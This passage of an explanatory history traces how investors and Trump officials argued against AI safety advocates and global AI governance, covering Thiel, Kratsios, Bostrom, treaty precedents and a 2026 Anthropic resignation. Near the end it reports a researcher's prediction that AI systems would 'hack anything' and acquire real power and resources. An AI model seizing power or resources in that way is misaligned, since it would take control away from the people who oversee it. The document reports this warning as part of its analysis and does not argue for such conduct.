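Thiel repeated the lectures in Rome in March 2026. In July, he and Sam Wolfe published an essay in First Things, *The Pope and the Antichrist*, which is nearly all about Pope Benedict XVI and a rival theologian. It mentions AI once, in a list of dangers that young people fear, and names no AI safety advocate. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) overstates the essay's connection to AI by describing it as a portrait of people who would regulate AI.

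Lichtenberg's better criticism of the theory is that nobody can discuss the merits of a rule with someone who thinks its supporters serve the Antichrist. He also finds it convenient that the theory condemns the people who would regulate Thiel's investments, including Palantir, which sells surveillance software to governments. The investor Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir with Thiel, defends him in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* as one of the leading thinkers of the age.

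Without the theology, Thiel is making the familiar argument that frightened people accept emergency powers that governments then keep. He is wrong, however, that nobody else worries about a world state. In 2008 Bostrom co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which included a chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan on the danger of permanent totalitarian rule. Caplan thought that a world government would make that danger much worse.

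### Kratsios at the United Nations

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made opposition to global AI governance the official American position at the UN Security Council on September 24, 2025, a year before Trump's speech to the UN. Axios (2025) quotes him as saying the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI".

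In the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), Kratsios argued that broad regulation encourages centralization and so increases "the danger that these tools will be used for tyranny and conquest". He also listed "so-called existential risk" among several ideological fixations that he considered dangers to progress. Kratsios therefore rejects the premise that AI poses an existential risk, whereas Thiel accepts it but fears that the response will be world government.

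Other speakers had already called for the kind of international oversight that Kratsios rejected. Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "coherent global regulatory frameworks" and for a binding ban, within a year, on weapons that kill without human control. Yoshua Bengio supported international "red lines" for AI and said that countries would need technology to verify one another's compliance. China's delegate, who spoke immediately before Kratsios, wanted the UN to have a central role. An American official could be wary of that without believing any theory about effective altruists.

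The UN had actually created two much weaker bodies, a scientific panel that assesses evidence and an annual discussion. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* describes the first session of that discussion, held the next day, as a chance for delegates to express their views.

Some poorer countries also wanted global rules to protect their sovereignty, because they worried about the distant, unaccountable power of the AI industry and the countries that host it. Sierra Leone's foreign minister complained about a few countries and companies holding "such immense power over the rest of the world". Pakistan's defense minister said that AI must not become "a tool of coercion or technological monopoly".

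Kratsios offered them an alternative in New Delhi the following February. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, he said that AI governance "must be local" and urged countries to build their own AI systems with American chips and models. But *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that Trump's order on AI exports also aims to spread American standards and governance models. A country that accepted the offer would avoid UN regulators but depend on suppliers that Washington can restrict.

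### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Thiel's best evidence is Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed), but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from simple materials at home.

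He hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, some discovery will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless civilization leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines that condition by three features: governments cannot reliably stop people before they act, the world has no reliable way to solve its hardest coordination problems, and human motives vary so much that somebody will want to cause destruction.

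The remedies Bostrom discusses are restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and effective global governance. To show what extreme policing might involve, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones that AI monitors for signs of danger. He chose the Orwellian name deliberately. National police could run the system, but a country that refused to join would leave the others exposed, so some global authority would have to make it join.

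Bostrom thinks the possibility of a black ball gives considerable reason to want both surveillance and global governance, but he warns that despots could use them to crush dissent. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but says nobody should be confident that it is false. Thiel describes the remedy accurately but leaves out the condition Bostrom attaches to it.

Bostrom's main examples are weapons and climate change. His case for watching everyone assumes a technology that almost anyone can use to cause a catastrophe. Training a frontier AI model currently takes a vast data center, so a government can regulate the few organizations that have one without watching everyone else.

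### What advocates have proposed for AI

Most concrete proposals start from those data centers. In a 2024 paper, Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues explained that compute governance is feasible because advanced chips are physical objects that officials can count, and only a handful of companies make them. They also warned that careless controls could invade privacy and concentrate power, and recommended leaving small-scale computing alone.

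Advocates disagree about how to use this kind of control. Yudkowsky demanded a halt in a March 2023 essay for *Time*. Two months later, OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, proposed an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The same year, Robert Trager and colleagues designed an organization that would certify countries, and Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a single world laboratory called MAGIC. MIRI published a draft treaty in November 2025.

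| Proposal | Who would hold power | Over what | How they would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Governments acting together | All large training runs, including military ones | Chip tracking, and air strikes on rogue data centers |
| OpenAI | An international agency | Projects above a high threshold of capability or computing | Inspections, audits and limits on deployment |
| Trager and colleagues | An organization that certifies countries, not companies | National regulation of civilian AI | Members restrict trade with countries that lack a certificate |
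| MAGIC | A consortium of member states | All development of advanced AI | Members ban such work everywhere else |
| MIRI's draft treaty | A coalition led by the United States and China | Large training runs, chip clusters and some research | Chip tracking, inspections and, in the last resort, action against violators |

OpenAI's proposed agency was narrower than the one Sacks feared. The company's leaders wanted it to concentrate on existential risk and let individual countries decide questions such as what an AI may say. They also rejected a halt, partly because they believed, as Thiel did, that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime".

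Yudkowsky accepted far more drastic enforcement. He wrote in an essay that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and run some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. But he assigned this enforcement to allied countries and didn't call for a world government in the essay.

MIRI's draft shows why a halt could grow more intrusive with time. It would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, one hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53, and would monitor clusters with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given model to a third every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. Regulators would then have to keep lowering the limit or stop researchers from finding better methods.

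Yudkowsky wants the limit on computing power to fall over time, and MIRI would restrict research too. Inspectors can count chips in a warehouse without learning much about anyone's private life, but enforcing restrictions on research means watching people. Thiel's line about keystrokes exaggerates what any of these proposals would require now, but surveillance is a real problem with a halt that lasts for decades.

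### The nuclear and chemical precedents

The third step of the argument is that only a power above nations can exercise control everywhere. Existing arms agreements are a good test of this claim because they cover most of the world and leave governments in place.

| | Treaty without inspectors | Treaty with an inspection agency | World government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rules | The states that join | The states that join | A central authority |
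| Who finds violations | Each state's own intelligence services | The agency's inspectors, as well as national intelligence services | The authority's police |
| Who punishes them | Other states | Other states or the UN Security Council | The authority's courts and police |
| Whether a country can leave | Usually, after giving notice | Usually, after giving notice | Not unless the authority lets it |
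| Example | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | None |

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons agree to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they aren't diverting nuclear material to bombs. Inspectors measure stocks, install cameras and seals, and report what they find. The agency's board can refer a violation to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. The agency has no army. Israel and then the United States acted on their own authority when they bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

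The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further. Its inspectors have verified the destruction of every stockpile that members declared, including that of the United States, which finished destroying its own in July 2023. A member can also demand an inspection almost anywhere in another member's territory at short notice, and the other has no right to refuse, although no member used this power in the convention's first 25 years.

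An American court case gives critics' fears some support. Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman, spread toxic chemicals on the car, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn. Federal prosecutors charged her under the law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2014 the US Supreme Court ruled that the law did not cover such a crime. Prosecutors had applied a treaty against chemical warfare to a domestic quarrel, but they were American officials, and an American court had the final say.

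These agreements show that countries can accept wide-ranging inspections without giving up their independence. They also show that countries can break the rules or withdraw. Iraq hid a nuclear program from inspectors until after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a bomb three years later. Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining the convention.

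A critic can use those failures to argue that AI safety might require something close to a world government. The world survived North Korea's bomb, but if a single superintelligence could kill everyone, as Yudkowsky believes, one violation would be too many, and an ordinary treaty would be too weak. Yudkowsky answers that the great powers should use force, but a small country whose data center they bombed might not consider this much better than world government.

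Advocates who are less certain of doom can answer this claim more easily, because their view doesn't require anyone to control every computer on Earth. If advanced AI is dangerous but not sure to be fatal, as they believe, an imperfect agreement can still lower the risk by slowing the most dangerous projects and giving researchers time to make them safer.

### Which proposals the charge fits

"Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)" comes closest to proposing a world government. It describes a body that would be "the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI", so whoever controlled that body could gain an enormous advantage over everybody else. Member states would direct it, and it would lack a world government's power over taxes, courts and armies. But if its AI became as powerful as the paper warns it could, those limits might not hold for long.

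MIRI's treaty and Yudkowsky's halt partly fit the charge of world government. Both would bind countries that never agreed to the rules, and both would need strong pressure on holdouts to work. But a group of states would hold the power, with the United States among its leaders. Thiel could still object that this power is unchecked, but the usual complaint about globalists, that foreigners would govern Americans, would not apply.

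The claim that AI safety leads to world government is weak for the agency and certificates proposed by OpenAI and Trager, respectively, because they resemble what existing bodies do for nuclear energy and aviation. It doesn't apply to national export controls at all. Safety advocates share the critics' fear of concentrated power, and Bengio put it first among the three risks he described to the Security Council.

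The state laws contain almost nothing international. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how its safety framework takes account of national standards, international standards and industry practice. The company writes the framework and California's attorney general enforces the law, so no foreign body gains authority. New York and Illinois also leave enforcement to their own officials.

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders described a sequence in which companies would first adopt safety measures voluntarily, individual countries would then require them, and an international agency might eventually take over. A critic might cite this to argue that state laws are only the beginning. But California can't commit the country to a world government by asking AI companies for safety reports, because the US Constitution forbids states to make treaties, and the president needs the consent of two-thirds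 of the senators present to ratify one.

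## How the claims spread among investors and into the White House, 2023 to mid-2026

The four claims began separately, and a small group of investors combined them over three years, mostly on podcasts and on X. Some of those investors then took posts in government. Marc Andreessen argued in June 2023 that big AI companies wanted protective rules, reporters documented the donors' grants that autumn, and by May 2025 David Sacks was calling AI safety agreements "globalist".

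In the table, a16z is short for Andreessen Horowitz, Andreessen's firm, and Y Combinator is a company that funds and trains start-ups.

| When | Who spoke, and where | Main audience | What they added |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Andreessen, in an essay | Founders and investors | Large AI companies want rules that keep out start-ups |
| July 2023 | Andreessen, on Joe Rogan's podcast | The general public | Washington listens differently when China comes up |
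| October 2023 | Andreessen, in a manifesto | Founders and investors | "Existential risk" is part of a long campaign against technology |
| November 2023 | Andreessen and accelerationist accounts, on X | People who work in technology | Effective altruists infiltrate companies |
| Summer 2024 | a16z and Y Combinator, in letters and a podcast | Founders and California politicians | A safety law could send developers to jail |
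| July 2024 | Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, on their podcast | Founders, partners and friends | Start-ups need Trump to win |
| Late 2024 | Andreessen, on Rogan's and Bari Weiss's podcasts | The general public | Biden officials planned to allow only a few AI companies |
| May 2025 | Sacks, on "All-In" | Investors and Trump supporters | The real agenda is global AI governance |
| Autumn 2025 | Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, on X | Political and technology circles | Donors fund an "industrial complex" |
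| March 2026 | Sacks, on X | The general public | Biden's AI staff went to work for Anthropic |

### FTX and the first arguments

Effective altruism had a good name in Silicon Valley until Sam Bankman-Fried's crypto exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. Sequoia Capital, one of the best-known venture firms, had put more than $200 million into FTX and published an admiring profile of Bankman-Fried that explained his plan to get rich in order to give the money away. Sequoia lost the whole investment. A year later, Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, described effective altruism in passing as "made infamous by disgraced crypto fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried". The fraud gave investors a reason to distrust effective altruists who later warned them about AI, though it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

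Those warnings became famous in the spring of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. On May 4, Vice President Kamala Harris and other officials discussed AI risks with the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Alphabet, according to Akin Gump's *Vice President Harris and Senior Administration Officials Meet with Tech CEOs* (2023). All four companies were large or very well funded, so investors in small start-ups had some reason to wonder who would shape the rules. Andreessen published his essay on regulatory capture a month after the meeting.

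In July Andreessen told Rogan what he had learned from lobbying in Washington. Fortune (2023) reports that he described having two very different conversations with the "exact same person". In one, he said, the government hated technology companies and wanted to damage them, while the other was about China. Andreessen may have believed the China argument, but he had also noticed that it worked, which helps to explain why investors who cared mostly about start-ups talked so much about China.

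### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

On October 16, 2023, Andreessen set out his wider philosophy in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). He wrote that growth comes mainly from technology, that free markets direct it best, and that people would die if AI were slowed. He called deaths that a blocked AI system could have prevented "a form of murder".

Like the advocates he opposed, Andreessen argued from the deaths that would follow if society made the wrong choice. The two sides disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and he gave no estimate.

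In a section called "The Enemy", Andreessen wrote that society had suffered "a mass demoralization campaign for six decades". He listed "existential risk" among the campaign's names, along with "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and the UN's "Sustainable Development Goals". He also outlined several of the later claims. He named cartels and regulatory capture as enemies, warned that technologically weak democracies "lose to their autocratic rivals", and opposed the "Universal and Homogeneous State", the philosopher Alexandre Kojève's term for a single state at the end of history. But he accused nobody of taking money, and he insisted that the enemies were bad ideas and "not bad people", a distinction his allies dropped within weeks.

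The manifesto ends with a list of "patron saints" that begins with two anonymous X accounts, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, and also includes Ada Lovelace and Adam Smith. Both accounts belonged to effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", the movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible. *Forbes* revealed that December that "Beff Jezos" was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and was starting an AI hardware company. According to Axios, the movement had grown through internet memes and private meetups. The manifesto gave it the public support of one of the world's most famous investors.

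Some people in the industry objected to the essay. In *Silicon Valley rushes to save the case for techno-optimism*, Jones (2023) called it a "hallucination of a manifesto" and described other technology figures' efforts to keep their optimism separate from Andreessen's. In *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, Meyer (2023) disputed Andreessen's statement that his philosophy wasn't political. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had interviewed Andreessen earlier that year, published a critical reply, and Andreessen blocked him on Twitter, according to the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* page on Kris Yotam's wiki.

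### The OpenAI board crisis

On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Two of the four directors who removed him had ties to effective altruism. Accelerationists saw the firing as proof that effective altruism was dangerous to companies, whether or not AI itself was dangerous.

Lichtenberg collected the posts from that weekend. Andreessen wrote "E/acc!" and reposted a thread in which a company founder told "doomer people" that they had wasted their one shot. The Beff Jezos account replied in the same thread, "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt," and advised readers to keep effective altruists off their boards.

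Sacks's complaint was more practical, and his post didn't mention effective altruism. He wanted Altman back, a board of "founders and investors who have skin in the game", and a conventional company instead of a nonprofit. Investors were about to value OpenAI at more than $80 billion, and they had just learned that a few directors with no obligation to them could dismiss its chief executive without warning. Several of OpenAI's investors pushed for Altman's return, as Axios notes, and he was back within five days.

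A law firm that investigated for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development, which weakens the story of a safety coup. But the events of that weekend had already changed the accusations against safety advocates. Andreessen had attacked their ideas in October 2023, and by November his allies were accusing them of secretly taking over institutions.

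### The campaign against SB 1047

In 2024 investors had a specific bill to fight, California's SB 1047. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required safety plans for the most expensive AI models. Its opponents included a16z and Y Combinator, both of which had direct access to thousands of founders.

The best-known claim against the bill was that it could send founders to jail. In its introduction to an interview with its partner Anjney Midha, a16z warned that misrepresenting a model's abilities to a new state agency "could land a developer in jail for perjury". Dozens of founders made a much stronger claim in a letter that Y Combinator organized. They said developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", according to *Lies and deception*, a hostile account.

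Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) explains why the founders were wrong. Developers would have submitted their safety plans under penalty of perjury, but perjury in California requires willfully stating something one knows to be false, so a founder who honestly failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed a crime. Wiener told the two firms, "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." Brookings grants that an ambitious prosecutor might have abused the clause, as some critics had warned. Legislators replaced the criminal penalty with a civil one before passing the bill.

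In a letter to Wiener on August 2, a16z (2024) argued that the bill would weaken America's position as "the global leader in technology". The firm also claimed that the bill covered anyone who fine-tuned a model (adapted an existing model with extra training), whatever the cost. Brookings calls this a misreading of the bill's definition of a developer. A company that fine-tuned somebody else's model would have had duties only if it spent more than $10 million doing so.

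Other objections were better, including one from Fei-Fei Li, a leading Stanford computer scientist. She argued that requiring developers to be able to shut down their models would discourage them from sharing models openly, because they can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded. According to Brookings, the wording was ambiguous until the final amendments limited the rule to models under the developer's control. Li also feared for university research, and was reportedly developing a start-up (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The start-up, World Labs, announced in September that a16z was among its main investors. The investment is a reason to read her argument closely, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

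According to *Lies and deception*, Nancy Pelosi cited Li and several California members of Congress when she came out against the bill, and OpenAI soon cited Pelosi and the same members in its letter of opposition. By the time the arguments against the bill reached Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed it, they seemed to come independently from a scientist, a group of politicians and an AI company, although these opponents had partly relied on one another.

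The coalition's makeup fits badly with the investors' later story. Many of its most prominent politicians were Democrats. The firms that said they were protecting start-ups from big companies were also on the same side as Google and Meta, which The Nation (2024) reported had taken unusually strong positions against the bill.

### "Little Tech" and the endorsement of Trump

While a16z's founders fought the bill, they were turning their complaints into a political program. In December 2023 Horowitz had announced that the firm would donate to candidates who supported "an optimistic technology-enabled future" and oppose those who wanted to "choke off important technologies". Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) named the program after "Little Tech", the firm's term for start-ups, in *The Little Tech Agenda*, published on July 5. They called bad government policy "the #1 threat" to these companies and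 described American technological supremacy as a political issue as important as any other.

The phrase "Little Tech" made the capture argument much more persuasive, because it placed the investors on the side of small companies. But a16z is itself a large firm. Birnbaum and Seddiq (2026) put its assets at $90 billion in *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy*. Karpf (2024), in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, noted that the firm had given nearly $50 million to political committees since Horowitz's announcement, most of it to one representing the cryptocurrency industry.

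AI was one of several reasons Ben Horowitz and Marc Andreessen endorsed Trump. On July 16, 2024, they compared the candidates on cryptocurrency, AI and taxes in *Trump Vs. Biden* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) and announced that they would back Trump. Fortune (2024) described a 90-minute recording in which the two men explained the decision to partners, friends and relatives and warned that Biden's regulators could reduce America to a declining power like Germany. Andreessen had endorsed Barack Obama in 2008 and Hillary Clinton in 2016. The Free Press found that he gave at least $4.5 million to pro-Trump super PACs.

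Access seems to have mattered too. The two men said on the podcast that they had met Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and his commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, but had tried and failed to meet the president. They had also asked at least half a dozen times to meet Gary Gensler, the securities regulator who was pursuing crypto companies. Trump had hosted them for dinner ten days earlier. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, which quotes these passages, concludes that access and power were the real motive, but the quotations show only that the snubs annoyed them.

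### Andreessen's account of the Biden meetings

After Trump won, Andreessen began telling large audiences a more dramatic story. He told Rogan in November 2024 that meetings with the Biden administration that spring were "the most alarming meetings I've ever been in". In Grabien's transcript, *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*, he says that officials planned "full government control" of a few large companies and told him not to bother with start-ups. In December he repeated the account to Bari Weiss of The Free Press. In one telling, he said that he and Horowitz had met "very senior people" in May 2024 and that officials would permit two or three companies.

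The story is important because it gave the capture theory a reported confession, which it had lacked. If officials had said this, the alliance between the government and the largest AI companies was a plan and not just a risk. Nobody else who was present has publicly confirmed it. TechCrunch (2024) pointed out that the other side's recollection was missing, that Andreessen hadn't said exactly whom he met, and that he had been warning against AI regulation since June 2023, long before these meetings.

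Ben Buchanan, who was Biden's special adviser on AI, gave a partial answer in March 2025. Klein (2025), in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, played him a recording of Andreessen's account and asked whether he had been there. Buchanan said that he had met Andreessen once and that they had discussed start-ups and competition. He didn't say outright that nobody had made the remarks. He defended the administration by its record:

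- Biden's executive order on AI had a long section on competition.
- Federal purchasing guidance favored buying AI from a wide range of suppliers.
- A government report in July 2024 found no evidence yet that would justify restricting open-weight models.
- The nearest thing to regulation was a duty to share the results of safety tests, which applied only to the top few companies. Buchanan said they had not asked for it and "weren't all thrilled".

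The July 2024 report is the strongest item on the list. Andreessen says officials told him in May that the days of releasing code on the internet were over, but the report, published by the same administration, reached the opposite conclusion about AI models.

Altman also contradicted Andreessen's account when Weiss raised it, saying he had heard of no such plan in his own meetings with the administration, TechCrunch reported. He told her he wanted regulation only for "new and untested" work at the frontier, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He had an obvious reason to deny the plan, since his company would have been one of the two or three winners.

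The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Buchanan came to the White House from a Georgetown University research center that a major investor in Anthropic had funded. That is a fair reason to treat him as an interested witness, though it doesn't change what the executive order and the report contain.

A misunderstanding could explain most of the conflict. Buchanan told Klein that the rising cost of training pushes AI toward big companies, and that the administration was working against this. Klein suggested that Andreessen was really arguing with people who wanted tight control of the most powerful models. If an official predicted that only a few companies could afford to compete, an investor in their rivals might have taken it as an announcement of policy. But this is a guess, and without notes from the meeting,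 nobody outside it can tell whether the official was making a prediction or a threat.

Sacks revived the story in March 2026, when he reposted a 2024 video of Andreessen with the comment "True." He added that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic as soon as the administration ended. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site, reported nearly 60 million views for the post. Andreessen mentions only himself and Horowitz on the investors' side, so Sacks's "True" isn't independent confirmation. Sacks had made the point about Anthropic's hiring ten months earlier on "All-In," while discussing global governance. The new post combined that charge with Andreessen's story and reached a far larger audience.

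### From the podcasts into the White House

Trump had no fixed view of AI before 2024. That February he called it "maybe the most dangerous thing out there", according to Third Way's *Who Has JD Vance's Ear on AI and Should We Be Concerned?* (2024). The memo also describes the close ties between his future running mate, JD Vance, and the investors. Vance met Peter Thiel in 2011 at a talk at Yale and later worked for one of his investment firms. Andreessen invested in the venture firm that Vance founded. Thiel introduced Vance to Sacks in 2021, and Sacks then raised money for Vance's Senate campaign. Both Thiel and Andreessen lobbied Trump to choose Vance as his running mate.

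Sacks had known Thiel since they were students, and they wrote a book together in the 1990s before working at PayPal. Sacks supported Mitt Romney in 2012, Clinton in 2016, and both Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Ron DeSantis before the 2024 election. Third Way found in October 2024 that he had spoken only occasionally about technology policy. Two months later Trump made him AI and crypto czar, and soon afterward named Krishnan, until recently a partner at a16z, an AI adviser.

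On July 23, 2025, the administration launched its AI Action Plan in a format the investors knew well, a live podcast recording. The event, held in Washington and called "Winning the AI Race", was hosted by "All-In" and the Hill and Valley Forum, a group of legislators and technology investors. Goldman (2025), in *Silicon Valley’s elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump’s AI Action Plan*, described several hundred attendees, American flags and patriotic music. Sacks, who had produced the plan with Krishnan, joined his "All-In" co-hosts on stage to interview Vance, Michael Kratsios and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

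Sacks told the audience that losing the race to China would be "unthinkable". Vance warned against regulating "ourselves to death". Goldman adds that Sacks said he had never expected to enter government until Trump came on the podcast.

During 2025 Sacks, then the official in charge of AI policy, went on a16z's podcast, where Andreessen and Horowitz interviewed him about regulation, export controls and China. The firm reposted the conversation in July 2026 as Horowitz, Andreessen and colleagues (2026), *Replay 2025*, on a page that still called him the White House czar four months after he had given up the title. a16z also lists an episode with Krishnan on open-source AI. By 2026 Andreessen had a seat on the president's science council, and CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* introduced him as a member that year. The interviewers on these shows often had money in the industry that the official helped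 to govern, and they and the official had held similar views before he took the job.

The network also worked in private. Birnbaum and Seddiq describe a16z as a key adviser on AI to White House officials and Republican congressional staff. *The Devil You Know*, Leicht's late-2025 analysis of the "tech right", argues that the tech right's power came from expertise and business ties rather than votes. This gave it the most influence over subjects that few voters cared about.

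Leicht uses the same idea to explain why Sacks attacked AI safety advocates more often than people who wanted to protect jobs or children, even though the advocates are friendlier to technology. Powerful Republicans shared the worries about jobs and children, but there were "no effective altruists in the GOP", so the advocates were safe to attack. The explanation is persuasive, although Leicht infers it from the political situation and not from anything Sacks said.

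Government policy never fully matched the investors' views. The Action Plan included research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and Leicht points out that it was far from Andreessen's manifesto. In May 2026 Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that officials were considering safety checks on new models after seeing what Anthropic's Mythos could do. The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120.

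### Why investors were receptive

Financial interest can explain why a16z looked for arguments against regulation, but not why it chose these particular ones. By late 2024 a16z had backed Elon Musk's xAI, the French developer Mistral and the chatbot company Character.AI, according to TechCrunch. Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures, had invested in Anduril, a defense company that uses AI in its weapons. Fewer rules would probably help such companies, but investors with similar portfolios reached different conclusions. Musk owned an AI company that SB 1047 might have covered, and he supported the bill, as Fortune (2024) noted.

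Investors' distrust of the Biden administration is well documented, though much of it had little to do with AI. The founders of a16z called themselves the largest crypto investors in the world, and they believed that Gensler was trying to destroy that business. Kris Yotam's wiki cites a *New York Times* report that Biden's proposed minimum tax on billionaires pushed Andreessen toward Trump. People who already think an administration is hostile are more likely to believe the worst about its AI policy, but nobody can say how much each grievance mattered.

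Everything Andreessen wrote in this period reflects libertarian beliefs. The manifesto praises Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman and compares central planning to starvation. Martin Casado, another a16z partner, argued more soberly that regulating AI would break with "30 to 40 years of policy" toward software. The strongest evidence that Andreessen was sincere is that his essays came out before the meetings and the endorsement. But his beliefs don't explain his choice of party, because he had supported Democrats for president while praising technology and markets. Libertarian beliefs are also hard to reconcile with an Action Plan in which the government promotes data centers and American exports.

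Personal ties best explain who got the jobs. Sacks, Vance and Kratsios had all worked with Thiel or for one of his firms before entering government, and Krishnan came from a16z. But these ties don't reliably predict what people believe. Reid Hoffman, who was an executive at PayPal with Thiel and Sacks, became one of their best-known opponents.

### Investors who disagreed

In *Superagency*, his 2025 book with Greg Beato, Hoffman called himself a "bloomer", someone who expects great benefits from AI but thinks developers should manage the risks as they go. He defended Anthropic against Sacks in October 2025. His firm had a stake in the company, which gave him the same kind of financial interest that he might have seen in his critics.

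The firms behind the 2023 responsible innovation pledge took a similar position. Responsible Innovation Labs, a group that General Catalyst helped establish, asked investors and start-ups to commit voluntarily to steps such as forecasting a product's risks and testing it for safety. The signatories wanted companies to regulate themselves, a much milder measure than creating a licensing agency, but Andreessen rejected even this.

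Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, used the China argument against Andreessen when the two men quarreled on X in March 2024, after Musk sued OpenAI (Confino, 2024, *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*). Khosla opposed giving away the most powerful models because he thought the United States had to win a technological contest with China. "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" he asked. Andreessen's firm was investing in companies that released their models. Each man recommended the policy that suited his own investments, and fear of China was an argument for both policies.

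No one is known to have surveyed venture investors on whether they think AI safety advocates are a donor-funded movement, a front for large companies or a step toward world government, and no one has published a network study tracing how these claims moved between firms. The United States has more than 3,000 venture firms, and the account above depends on fewer than a dozen people. In the summer of 2024, more than 100 venture capitalists, including Hoffman and Khosla, publicly pledged to support Kamala Harris, so even the swing to Trump was far from unanimous. The record shows what some prominent investors said and how several of them came to advise a president, but not what most venture investors believe.

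## September 2026: a resignation, a backlash and the president's UN speech

On the evening of September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Two weeks later, President Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Between the two events, investors, a Pentagon account and Trump used all four claims against people who shared Coxon's fears.

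### Coxon's seven posts

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. In a thread of seven posts, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". The thread makes several kinds of statement, which need different kinds of evidence:

- He predicted that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and would acquire real power and resources.
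- He reported that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that some who sound calm in the press admit their fear in private.
- He explained that Anthropic understands the danger but keeps racing because its people believe nobody else will act responsibly.
- He proposed that American AI companies agree to pace their work, and thought that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

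He did not ask for a world authority, or mention the UN.

The thread had 169 million views by September 13, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a technology blogger's account of the episode. That was 28 times as many as Jan Leike, a well-known safety researcher, got when he announced his resignation from OpenAI in 2024. X counts a view whenever a post appears on a screen, so the thread had far fewer than 169 million readers.

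Anthropic staff largely agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Other colleagues called the thread "broadly accurate", according to paddo. These replies publicly confirmed part of what Coxon said he had heard in private, which matters for the later dispute about his honesty.

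### Amodei's essay

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the company Coxon had just accused, said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on September 12, he called for slower development and independent evaluation. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the call.

Amodei and Coxon agreed about the danger, and paddo concludes that they had never really disagreed about the facts. But Coxon thought it was hubris for a private company to enter the last stage of the race at all, while Amodei meant to keep building, at a more careful pace.

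After the essay, critics had to explain why the heads of three leading AI companies agreed with people the critics had been calling doomers. One possible explanation was regulatory capture, since an agreed slowdown could protect the leading companies' positions. The donor theory fit less well, because Altman and Musk were bitter opponents who had recently fought each other in court, and neither needed a grant from Dustin Moskovitz.

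### Trump's "hoax" posts

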